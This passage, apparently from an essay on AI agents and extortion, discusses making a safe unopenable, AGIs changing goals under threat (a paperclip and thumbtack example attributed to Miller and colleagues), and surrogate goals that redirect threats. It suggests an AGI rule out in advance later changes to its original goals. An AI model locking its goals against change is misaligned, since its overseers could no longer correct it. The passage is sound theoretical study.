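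Inability avoids this problem because a keeper who can't open the safe doesn't have to classify demands, but she also can't open it for honest customers. An AGI that could reliably tell extortion from trade would probably do better by changing its goals. One that couldn't might prefer to put a few especially dangerous things out of its own reach.

Changing goals also carries risks. In another of their examples, an AGI that wants paperclips allies with one that wants thumbtacks, and each adopts half of the other's goal. A third AGI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens war unless both adopt its goals. They agree, because by their shared goals the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips. The first AGI agreed to both changes and now works against the only thing it originally wanted. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have ruled out in advance any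 later change that was worse by its original goal.

An agent could also redirect threats towards something harmless. The paperclip maximiser could visibly come to hate green paperclips, so that enemies who wanted to hurt it would make them and increase the total number of paperclips. Similarly, work on surrogate goals for language models gives an agent an extra goal in the hope that threateners will target that goal instead of something its owner cares about. Redirected threats still get made but are meant to be harmless, whereas the keeper's ignorance removes the reason to make a threat.
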